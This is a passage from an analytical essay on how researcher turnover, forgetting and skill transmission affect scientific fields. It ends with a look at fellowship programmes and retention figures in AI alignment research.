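Training may also take longer as a field advances. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The burden of knowledge and the ‘death of the Renaissance man’* (2009) that each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, so its members must study longer to reach the frontier, or specialise more narrowly and rely on teams. He used this to explain why doctorates have lengthened, why collaboration has grown, and why productivity growth did not speed up during the 20th century although far more people were doing research.

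If training lengthened by one month every year, it would go from two years to four in 24 years, and the productive share of a five-year career would fall from 60% to 20% even if nobody left sooner. Specialising avoids some of this, since a student who learns only one technique can start work earlier. But somebody still has to understand the whole project, and that person needs the longer training.

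*Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay, objects that discoveries often make old knowledge unnecessary. Once astronomers had accepted that the planets go round the sun, they could improve the theory by changing circular orbits to ellipses, without using Ptolemy's complicated earth-centred system. This describes what later students had to learn better than it describes how the discovery happened. Johannes Kepler, who discovered that the orbits are elliptical, first tried to fit the orbit of Mars with an equant, one of Ptolemy's devices. A breakthrough may therefore need someone with long training, even if it reduces the training that later students need.

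Jones's argument therefore depends on new work building on old results more often than replacing them. This is largely true in mathematics, because proofs rest on earlier theorems. In a young field whose methods change every few years, newcomers can catch up sooner and a short career wastes less.

### Organisational forgetting

Economists call the loss of know-how that a firm has gained through its work organisational forgetting. In the standard model, a stock of know-how loses a fixed share each year while new work adds to it:

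Kₜ = (1 − d)Kₜ₋₁ + q.

Here Kₜ is the stock at the end of year t, d is the share lost each year, and q is the amount new work adds each year. The stock stops growing at q/d, where losses equal gains. The table shows two groups that start with nothing and add ten units a year.

| Year | Stock if 5% decays each year | Stock if 30% decays each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 |
| 5 | 45 | 28 |
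| 10 | 80 | 32 |
| 20 | 128 | 33 |
| Long run | 200 | 33 |

The groups look similar for the first two years, so a young field could have a serious forgetting problem without anyone noticing. In the long run, the low-decay group has six times as much know-how as the high-decay group, with the same amount of new work. If new work then stopped for five years, the low-decay group would keep 77% of its stock and the high-decay group 17%. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a similar risk for firms in a recession, when slower production can cause institutional memory to fade.

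Only part of this decay comes from turnover, since people who stay also forget. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet found that turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting in ambulance companies as the decay of individual skills did. The balance varies between workplaces. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that hiring and firing had no significant effect on productivity in the American shipyards that built Liberty ships during the Second World War.

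Skills that fade through lack of practice can come back. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* followed US military doctors whose deployments to combat zones were close to random. Surgeons' patients were readmitted 48% more often in the first two months after the surgeon returned, but surgeons regained their earlier standard within six months. Obstetricians performed more caesarean sections for up to nine months after returning. A model with a single decay rate treats these temporary losses like the permanent loss of a colleague.

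The model matters for turnover only if know-how leaves with the people who have it. When researchers leave, their papers, data and code remain, but the skill of making an experiment work may be lost. If half of a field's know-how were unwritten and divided equally among its authors, the field would lose 5.5% of its total know-how each year at the US turnover rate of 11%. The real loss is probably smaller, because many who leave are recent entrants and their colleagues often know some of the same things.

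### March's model of exploration and exploitation

Turnover can only do harm in the forgetting model, but it can also help in a model that the organisation theorist James March presented in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement and use of what an organisation already knows. Organisations tend to drift towards exploitation because its rewards come sooner and are more certain.

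The model represents reality as 30 facts, each with two possible values. There are 50 people, and each person's belief about each fact is equally likely to start out right, wrong or missing. The organisation also has a "code", the set of beliefs it accepts and teaches, which starts out blank.

In each period, people learn from the code. Where someone's belief differs from the code, that person adopts the code's belief with probability p₁, which measures how fast the organisation socialises its members. The code also changes in response to people, but only to those who are right about more facts than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability

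1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ,

where p₂ measures how readily the code changes and k is the number in the group who disagree with it minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5, a majority of one changes the code half the time and a majority of three changes it 87.5% of the time.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves because the code changes to match the beliefs of well-informed people, and everyone else copies the code, including its mistakes. Eventually all 50 people hold the same beliefs as the code, and learning stops whether or not those beliefs are right.

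Fast learning from the code brings this point closer. An unusual belief has a 10% chance of lasting one period when p₁ is 0.9, but a 59% chance of lasting five when p₁ is 0.1, which gives the code more time to pick it up if it is correct. March found that final knowledge was by far the highest when the code changed quickly but people learned from it slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Most of the useful variety came from the slow learners, though the fast learners gained most from it.

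March then added turnover by giving each person a fixed chance of leaving in every period and replacing each leaver with a recruit whose beliefs were random. This always lowered the average knowledge of individuals, because recruits knew less than the people they replaced. Moderate turnover improved the code when people learned fast, but more turnover only made the code worse when they learned slowly.

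For example, suppose the code is right about 20 facts and wrong about ten, and everyone agrees with it. On arrival, a recruit with random beliefs has about one chance in 23,000 of being right about more facts than the code. After one period, a fast learner (p₁ = 0.9) has adopted most of the code but may still hold an unusual belief or two, and the chance has risen to about 9%. If 10% of the staff leave each period, five recruits replace them, so one of these recruits can improve the code every two or three periods. A slow learner (p₁ = 0.1) needs about 20 periods to have a similar chance, and only 12% of recruits stay that long.

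Newcomers are therefore most useful when they have learned most of what their colleagues know but do not yet agree with all of it. Someone who leaves before reaching that stage contributes almost nothing to the code.

Turnover matters more if reality changes. March ran the model with a 2% chance that each fact would reverse in any period. A code that started out perfect and never changed would match 72% of the facts after 20 periods and 51% after 100, which is hardly better than guessing. In the simulations without turnover, the code improved at first and then declined to chance, because everyone agreed with it, so nobody could correct it. With 10% turnover, it stayed moderately accurate.

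*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which added more features of real organisations to the simulation, also found that low turnover was beneficial and reduced the harm from fast socialisation. March saw a conflict of interest in this, because people do best if they can stay while others come and go, which gives them a reason to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for others. Universities with a few permanent professors and many temporary researchers look rather like this.

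The benefit depends on recruits who do not already think like the organisation. March warned that choosing people whose beliefs are closer to the organisation's would greatly reduce the benefit. Research does not meet this condition well when professors select students who share their interests and then teach them their own methods. A recruit from another discipline fits March's model better. Teams with more beginners tend to write more disruptive papers, which is consistent with his argument, but the correlation is too weak to show that turnover improves a whole field.

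The model also requires a way to tell who knows more than the code contains. In science, experiments and proofs can show this, but often slowly. When researchers in a field can't tell whether a newcomer is right, they may ignore a good idea or adopt a bad one.

People in March's model cannot learn directly from each other. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, allowed this and added tacit knowledge, which nobody can codify. Their results both extended and qualified March's conclusions. This version is closer to a laboratory, where a student learns some techniques only by working beside someone who has mastered them.

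### How many newcomers can mentors train?

March's recruits learn equally fast however many of them arrive, but real newcomers compete for the time of experienced people. Suppose that newcomers need mentoring for two years, that the number of entrants grows by a fraction g each year and that a fraction h of all authors leave each year. By the same reasoning as in the earlier formula for a growing field, the number of newcomers for each experienced researcher is

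[(1 + g)/(1 − h)]² − 1.

| Growth per year | Newcomers per experienced researcher, 10% leaving each year | Newcomers per experienced researcher, 30% leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 3.9 | 7.2 |

High turnover adds to the mentoring load even in a field that hardly grows. If each newcomer takes up 20% of a mentor's time, mentoring takes 6% of experienced researchers' time in the slow-growing field with low turnover. In the field that doubles every year and loses 30% of its authors, it would take 143%, so some newcomers would have to wait or manage with less help. Either could lengthen their training, which would leave even more people in need of a mentor.

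Mentoring also affects how long a newcomer must stay to be worth training. A mentor who spends 20% of their time on a newcomer for two years gives up 0.4 years of work. If the trained newcomer is as productive as the mentor, they make up for that work by staying more than 2.4 years, including the training. If a year of the mentor's work is worth three of the newcomer's, the threshold is 3.2 years. By this estimate, a placement of a few months is worthwhile only if the person stays in the field afterwards or needs much less training.

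These figures count every experienced researcher as a mentor and nobody else. Many researchers never supervise anyone, which makes the shortage worse, but doctoral students often ease it by teaching newer students. The formula also gives everyone the same chance of leaving, but experienced authors are less likely to leave. A field with the same overall turnover therefore has more potential mentors than the table shows.

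Who leaves can matter as much as how many do. *Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning* applies March's model to firms with several units and takes account of corporate staff's role in socialising new employees. In a laboratory, losing the one person who trains everybody could do more damage than losing several trainees.

### Losing skills in small groups

A skill can also deteriorate each time one person learns it from another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain why Tasmanians appear to have lost technologies such as bone tools and cold-weather clothing. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more.

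In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous round. Most do worse than that person, typically by an amount α. Their results vary, with a spread β, so a lucky few do better. In the next round, everyone copies the best of these learners. The average skill changes in each round by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the best person before them. Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than

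e^(α/β − 0.577).

| Typical loss divided by spread (α/β) | Learners needed to avoid losing the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |

If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 starts to deteriorate, while one with a ratio of 5 keeps improving, but more slowly. This matches Henrich's account of Tasmania, where simple stone tools improved slightly while more complex technologies disappeared.

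The model doesn't include a turnover rate, but each round can stand for a handover from one generation to the next. Faster turnover means more handovers in a decade, which speeds up the loss of skill below the threshold. Above the threshold, it speeds up improvement, as long as learners still have time to learn properly. Short stays make that less likely, which increases α. If experts leave before others have learned from them, there are also fewer people worth copying.

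Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that the result depends on everyone copying the best person. When they modelled learners who copied only their parents, or the most common behaviour, a larger population no longer brought greater skill. Many studies of small societies suggest that people learn mainly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues also pointed out that learners can make up for the loss of an expert by practising more, and that people who get worse at fishing with nets may trade more or accept a smaller catch instead of switching to a simpler method.

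Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If only a fraction p of learners copy the best person, the change in average skill is multiplied by p, so it is slower but the threshold stays the same. This equation assumes that those who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose skill like everyone else, the threshold rises to roughly 1/p times its original level, because only those who copy the best person are likely to surpass them. With half of learners copying the best, a skill that needed 1,674 learners would need about 3,350. This is a weakness in the reply, but population size still matters unless hardly anyone learns from the best.

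Evidence from traditional societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. But *Expanding the causal menu* cites a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did. Henrich and colleagues answered that many of the negative tests counted everyone in a population, when what matters is how many people share information. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until researchers measure who learns from whom.

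A large group may also have less of an advantage in skills whose parts depend on each other. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, represented a skill as a string of elements and compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. An error affects only one element of a simple skill, but in a complex skill it can also spoil others that were working. The larger population did better with simple skills. As complexity increased, it no longer consistently accumulated more skill over the generations than the smaller one, though its best members still outperformed the smaller population's best.

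Querbes and colleagues gave two reasons. The most skilled people stood out less, so learners copied less skilled ones more often. Copying errors also kept disrupting what earlier generations had achieved. If a method has 20 steps and learners get each one wrong 1% of the time, 18% of them will make at least one mistake. The researchers also argued that the best teachers can be harder to find in a larger population. A growing research field could therefore have more good mentors while many newcomers still can't find one.

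Researchers, unlike toolmakers, can write down their methods and check the results. If clear instructions reduced α/β from 8 to 6, the number of learners needed would fall from 1,674 to 227. But Henrich assumes that everyone copies the best person, whereas a doctoral student usually learns most from one supervisor. Also, very few people may share a skill. For a technique with five practitioners, the model predicts decline if the typical loss at each handover is more than about 2.2 times the spread. Such a technique could disappear after a few departures even if its field is growing.

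## What happened to research when people left or newcomers arrived?

The effect of a departure is hard to measure because people often leave when their research is going badly. If a laboratory publishes less after two students quit, a failing project may have caused both. Economists have therefore looked for departures unrelated to the research, chiefly early deaths and the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists. Scientists who lose an eminent collaborator publish less for years, while outsiders bring new ideas into the field. Much less is known about the effect of juniors leaving. The closest estimate is for inventors, and it shows little effect on the earnings of the colleagues who stay.

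### Leading scientists who died suddenly

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. On average, they were 57 and had published 139 papers. The study followed 5,267 of their coauthors who held faculty posts at US medical schools. It matched nearly all of these coauthors to similar scientists whose eminent coauthors were still alive, and compared how the two groups' output changed, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

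After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was smaller but still statistically significant. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output did not recover. The average star had 47 coauthors, so an 8% fall for each adds up to the output of nearly four coauthors.

Most of these coauthors were not working with the star at the time. On average, their last joint paper was more than nine years old, so the loss of a partner on a current project cannot explain much of the fall. Frequent coauthors, recent coauthors and the star's former students did not lose significantly more than the rest. Coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost the most. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the stars had mattered more for their ideas than for their skills or their contacts with funders.

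The main weakness for studying short careers is that the data include only people who obtained a faculty post, so they omit students who gave up science after a supervisor's death.

A star's death also differs greatly from a junior author's exit. A departing student might have three coauthors instead of a star's 47, so even if each lost 8% of their output, the total loss would be about a quarter of one person's work. Students who leave can usually finish a paper, hand over their data and answer questions afterwards. They are also less likely to be the main source of their colleagues' ideas.

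### Inventors who lost a co-inventor

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied people with more ordinary records. They linked US patents to tax data and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and had averaged 2.5 patent applications each. They compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 people whose co-inventors were similar to the deceased but had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% lower.

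Only people who had worked directly with the deceased did worse afterwards. Other inventors at the same firm produced slightly more patents than before, perhaps because they had a better chance of promotion or more resources. People who had worked with the deceased's collaborators, but never with the deceased, showed no detectable change. A firm may therefore lose less than the deceased's collaborators do.

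Most of the loss came from joint work that never happened. The survivors' patent count fell by about 9%, but by only about 3% when Jaravel and colleagues left out patents shared with the deceased. Most survivors did not fully replace the missing projects by working with other people.

The loss was also greater when two people had worked together longer. On average, a survivor lost $3,873 a year, and each additional year between a pair's first and last joint patents added about $1,063 to that. Jaravel and colleagues tested whether this was because some pairs were a good match from the start, and found that the evidence better fitted partners learning to work together over several projects. If research teams develop in the same way, a colleague who leaves after one year takes away less of this shared experience than one who leaves after ten, but a team whose members all leave after a year never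 builds much of it.

Death is more final than most departures, and grief might also reduce a survivor's output. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye avoided both problems by studying US inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on teamwork later produced fewer and less influential patents, while those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. The cause is less certain than in the study of deaths, because a failing firm may have been a poor place to invent even before its bankruptcy. Still, the result suggests that separation alone can harm inventors' later work, and that keeping part of a team together limits the harm.

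### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study how the dismissals affected the departments, the colleagues who stayed and the students.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the damage from Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical facilities had a quarter of that effect, and output later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did far more harm than dismissing others, because stars help a department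 attract other successful scientists.

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) examined the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained at German universities. Jaravel and colleagues cite its estimate that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Losing other colleagues at the same university had no such effect. This is compatible with the lasting decline of whole departments, because a department that loses three good physicists and cannot hire equally good ones produces less even if everyone else publishes as much as before.

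The students of dismissed professors did worse too. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a mathematics department raised a PhD student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. Losing senior people can therefore reduce the number of students who go on to long careers.

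These studies track the effects of a clear cause over a long period, but they describe an unusual time. Many fields now depend on costly equipment such as particle accelerators, so losing facilities might do more harm today. Departments in Nazi Germany also had few ways to replace the people they lost, whereas a university that loses a doctoral student can normally recruit another the next year.

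### Who replaces a leading scientist?

A scientist's death can benefit their field even though it harms their collaborators. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It defines 3,076 narrow subfields around their recent papers, using the words and subject terms in each article rather than citations, and compares these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

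After a star died, papers by the star's past collaborators fell by about 21%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, they would write about two fewer and other people about eight more. The overall increase was about 5%, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. These counts leave out the star's own papers, so they do not account for the work the star would have done.

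The kind of research changed more clearly than the amount. The extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They dealt with the subfield's main topics, but they cited more recent work and mostly did not build on the star's papers. Azoulay and colleagues compared them to many small revolutions, though the papers did not overturn what researchers in the subfield already believed.

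Most of the new contributors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The stars do not seem to have kept them out deliberately, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on grant review panels and only three had edited journals. Outsiders were more likely to enter after the death of an especially accomplished star, which suggests that they had been reluctant to compete with someone so prominent. Tentative evidence also indicates that fewer outsiders entered where the remaining scientists formed a close group or where the star's collaborators controlled funding or publication.

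This supports the idea in March's model that people who do not share an organisation's beliefs can improve what it knows. But many of the newcomers to these subfields were established researchers from neighbouring areas, who already knew how to run a study. Most of the authors the researchers could identify were medical-school faculty or held government grants. A student who did much of the work on one of these papers and then left science would not be in the data, so the study cannot show how much short-career authors contributed to the renewal.

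The results may not apply to fields organised differently. Biomedical research has many small, fairly independent subfields. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or to particle physics, where a few enormous teams dominate.

### New partners and familiar ones

*The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* measured a team's "freshness" by the extent to which its members had not worked together before. Papers from fresher teams tended to be more original and to influence a wider range of disciplines, and the difference was larger in bigger teams.

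New members predicted a team's originality better than new links between existing members did. Suppose that Ana and Ben have each written papers with Chloe but never with each other. A paper by all three creates a new link but adds no new member, because each of them has already worked with someone on the team. If Dev joins after working with none of them, the team has a new member.

This does not contradict the finding that inventors suffer when they lose a long-standing partner, because the two studies measured different things. An established pair may complete more projects because they know how to work together, while a new pair may be more likely to try something unusual. A laboratory that replaced everybody each year could then produce fewer papers, but more original ones on average.

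The cause is uncertain because scientists choose their teams. Someone with an unusual idea may look for a new partner with skills that existing colleagues lack, in which case the idea led to the new partnership. A new team member can also be a senior professor, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of replacing one student with another.

### Ageing scientists and new ideas

If scientists become attached to older ideas, a field might benefit when the most experienced people leave. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, analysed about 241 million articles and based their main results on 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least 20 years. The works these scholars cited were on average eight years old at the start of their careers and 12 years old after 40 years. The work a scholar cited most often had typically appeared shortly before the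 scholar's own first paper. Scholars also became more likely to criticise other people's work as they aged, and they disproportionately criticised younger authors.

Cui and colleagues found that topics changed more slowly in fields where more people had published for 20 years or longer. Older scientists may hold a field back, or young scientists may avoid fields that have run out of new topics. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, which favours the first explanation, but Cui and colleagues acknowledged that they could not identify the cause. For example, new funding could attract young people to a field and then, a few years later, lead to new topics.

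The three returned to the question with Yiling Lin in *Science* in May 2026, using data on 12.5 million scientists. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, scientists' papers became less disruptive over their careers but more novel, meaning they combined older work in new ways. The team also compared preprints with their published versions and concluded that older reviewers push younger authors to cite older research.

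Larrègue and Gingras (2026) dispute the measure itself in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. A paper can have a positive disruption score if two later papers cite it without citing its references and a third cites both. Positive scores went to 57.5% of papers from Iraq and 56% from Nigeria, but only 26.9% from China, although the average career age in all three countries was between five and six years. Larrègue and Gingras suggest the score may reflect small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for citing local work.

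This is a strong objection to ranking countries by disruption. It is weaker against the finding about careers, for which the 2026 study followed 64,385 scientists who had each published for at least 40 years. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also found a decline with academic age using several other citation measures. But all of these measures depend on citations, and older scientists cite differently. Suppose an older author cites a famous paper from the 1980s and a younger author cites an obscure one from last year. Researchers who later cite these authors are more likely to also cite the famous paper than the obscure one, which lowers the older author's score even if the two authors' own papers are equally original. The same doubt applies to evidence that beginners and fresh teams are more disruptive.

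The 2026 study also looked for a causal effect of retirement. In 1994, American universities had to stop forcing professors to retire, so Cui and colleagues compared the age of the works cited by US and British scientists before and after that year. They concluded that the change had made American scientists cite older literature. Larrègue and Gingras replied that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years, and that the two countries had begun to diverge around 1989. In Web of Science data for 1995 to 2024, cited works were on average 10 years old in the United States and 9.9 in the United Kingdom.

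Abolishing the retirement rule may have changed too little to provide a good test. Blau and Weinberg (2017), in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly*, found that the abolition helped reduce retirement among older scientists, but that most of the workforce's ageing came from the large generation born after the Second World War. A small change in who stayed would be unlikely to visibly affect the average age of all cited papers in the country.

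Even if older scientists slow a field down, rapid turnover among juniors may not help. Suppose a department has ten professors who stay for 30 years and 90 temporary researchers who stay for three. Each year, 30 temporary researchers leave, but a professorship becomes vacant only once every three years. The department's annual turnover is about 30%, but the professors, who choose its topics and review other scientists' papers, change very slowly.

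### When a junior colleague is lost

Jaravel and colleagues come closest to estimating what happens when a junior person leaves. They divided both the deceased inventors and the survivors into quarters by earnings three years before the death, as a rough guide to seniority. The table shows the estimated change in the survivor's annual earnings.

| Earnings of the deceased | Survivor in the lowest quarter | Survivor in the second quarter | Survivor in the third quarter | Survivor in the highest quarter |
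|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −$2,652 | −$1,301 | +$1,298 | +$902 |
| Second quarter | −$3,573 | −$2,798 | −$810 | −$1,308 |
| Third quarter | −$5,656 | −$4,151 | −$3,243 | −$2,939 |
| Highest quarter | −$6,566 | −$5,132 | −$4,853 | −$7,037 |

Survivors lost most when the deceased had been among the highest earners. When the deceased had been in a lower earnings quarter than the survivor, none of the six estimates was statistically significant, though each is imprecise. Their average, weighted by precision and assuming they are independent, is a loss of about $360 a year, with a margin of error from a loss of about $1,500 to a gain of about $800. Any loss in these cases is therefore probably well below the average of $3,873 across all survivors.

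Losing a junior colleague can set research back even when it has little effect on a senior colleague's earnings. If the only technician who can operate a machine leaves, for example, the project may stop for six months while the senior scientist's salary stays the same. The estimate also includes the benefit of any replacement the employer hired, so the loss could be larger in a field with few trained people to hire. Low earnings are only an approximate sign of being junior, and patent holders are a more selective group than people with one or two papers.

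Evidence on ordinary staff turnover is mixed even outside science, as the studies of ambulance companies and wartime shipyards showed. Neither workplace closely resembles a laboratory, where people expect doctoral students to leave and can plan for it.

The evidence on junior turnover therefore supports only the conclusion that a senior inventor's earnings change little, on average, after a lower-paid co-inventor dies. None of these studies measured what a laboratory or a field loses when junior authors leave after a few years, or whether their replacements bring enough new ideas to make up for that loss.

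## How long do people stay in AI alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. It includes examining a model's internal workings, testing for deception and finding ways to supervise systems that can do more than their supervisors. Most of the available figures describe AI safety, a wider field that includes alignment as well as misuse, security and government policy.

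There is no known survival curve for alignment researchers. The programmes that train newcomers report that 75% to 90% of their former fellows work in AI safety. But these figures combine people who finished a few months ago with people who finished years ago, and the programmes seldom report how many former fellows they managed to trace.

### The main fellowships

Many people enter alignment through a fellowship, a fixed-term research placement with a mentor. The audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work* cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programmes in 2026. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, now runs three cohorts a year, and its *Summer 2026* describes the largest so far. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own programme, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship.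 LASR Labs in London puts its participants in teams of three or four.

| Programme | Length | Size | Funding per person | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks (10 in autumn 2026) | 120 fellows in summer 2026 | $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month for computing | A research project |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing | A public result, such as a paper |
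| Astra | Five months | Over 40 mentors in early 2026 | $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for computing | A research project, or a new organisation |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | 12 to 16 people | £15,000 in total, food and flights | One submitted paper per team |

Two other programmes are online and take less time. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* offers three-month projects for 5 to 20 hours a week, ending with a presentation day for AI safety organisations. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reports that it had 309 participants in autumn 2025. SPAR offered more than 130 projects the following spring. AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects that last about three months. Its organisers planned stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 a person, but only if they could raise the money.

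Many fellows stay longer than these lengths suggest. MATS (2025) reported that about 75% of its fellows continue for another six to 12 months, so a typical stay is nine to 15 months. MATS now grants the extension to more than 80% of the fellows who apply for it and pays them $7,680 a month during it. Astra has also become longer. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists a three-month programme and a three-month extension for the cohort that started in January 2026, while Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists a single period from September 2026 to February 2027.

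Other people move from one fellowship to another. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. MATS has also created a longer position for experienced researchers, the MATS Residency, which lasts between six months and two years and takes up to 30 people a year.

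Not every fellow works on alignment. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026) lists five branches of the programme, including machine learning systems and economics as well as AI safety. Clay's nine fellowships include several in policy and one in journalism.

### From application to paper to job

An applicant to MATS first describes their background, answers some short questions, takes a 20-minute reasoning test and names two referees. Those who want to run experiments on AI models then take one or two standard assessments, which can include three to five hours of coding. The remaining applicants choose and rank research groups, known as streams. The mentors who lead each stream may interview applicants or set further tests before ranking them, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to make offers. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for the 120 places, according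 to MATS.

Nina Panickssery joined the summer 2023 cohort, when each stream still reviewed its own applicants. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, mentored Panickssery. The fellowship led to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which describes a way to make a language model show a behaviour more or less often. The method compares the model's internal activity on pairs of contrasting examples, averages the differences, and adds that average to the model's activity as it writes. The paper won an award in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Panickssery became a research scientist at Anthropic and has since mentored SPAR and MATS fellows.

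This career appears in MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a page meant to attract applicants, so this example is probably more successful than most. Two other alumni on the page, both from the summer 2022 cohort, took less direct routes. Johannes Treutlein started a PhD before joining Anthropic in 2024. Thomas Larsen worked at a research institute, left to found an advocacy organisation and now works on AI forecasting.

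### How many fellows stay?

The programmes' figures look similar, but they measure different things.

| Source | Date | Who it covers | Share in the field | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey | Early to mid-2024 | 72 alumni from the first four programmes | 78% | Working or interning on alignment, or researching it independently |
| MATS | December 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% | Working in the field |
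| MATS | By September 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2026 | 75% | Working in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Astra | 2026 | First cohort | Over 80% | Full-time AI safety role |
| LASR Labs | 2026 | Previous cohorts | 90% | Have "gone on to work in AI safety/security" |
| Clay | Undated | LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships | About 80% | Clay's own judgement |

LASR Labs has the highest figure and the loosest measure. It counts anyone who has "gone on to work" in the field, including someone who left a safety job after six months, so the figure can't fall as people leave. The 78% in the MATS survey includes independent researchers, who were 29% of respondents. Some of them may have had grants and others may have been looking for work, so only 49% of respondents clearly had a job or internship in alignment.

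The same survey is the most informative because its response rate is known. Richards reported that 46% of alumni from the programmes between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023 had answered, which implies about 157 alumni. Most of them had finished roughly six months to two years before the survey. The share of all alumni still in the field would be 36% if none of those who did not answer were still in it, 90% if all of them were, and 57% if they were half as likely to be as those who answered.

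People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, and the results show a small sign of this. MATS later learned of three alumni working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two of the three first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. The published figure for such work was 1.4%, or one person in 72. Three people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the late answers suggest that the early ones were not a random sample.

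A later MATS survey has the same problem. It had 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025, when MATS had trained roughly 450 people, and MATS warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

LinkedIn data doesn't depend on people responding, but it has a similar bias. Clay could include only people who listed a fellowship on their profile, an estimated third to half of all alumni. Someone who now works in banking may leave a three-month alignment fellowship off their profile. The profiles also included people who were still in a fellowship, and Clay judged quickly, without a formal definition, who worked in AI safety. About 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Whether they have left the field depends on how broadly one defines safety work.

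Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, checked the public claims of 17 programmes. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their figures, and none compared its fellows with similar people who had not taken part. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that such people might well have entered the field anyway. Programmes may therefore have high retention partly because they choose people who already meant to stay. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster. Researchers could measure that separate benefit by how long people take to find their first job in the field.

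### The same 75% can hide different careers

Even an accurate share of alumni in the field would not show how long they stay. MATS's current figure covers everyone who finished before 2026. Only about a third of them attended its first four programmes, so most of the others finished in 2024 or 2025 and have had little time to leave.

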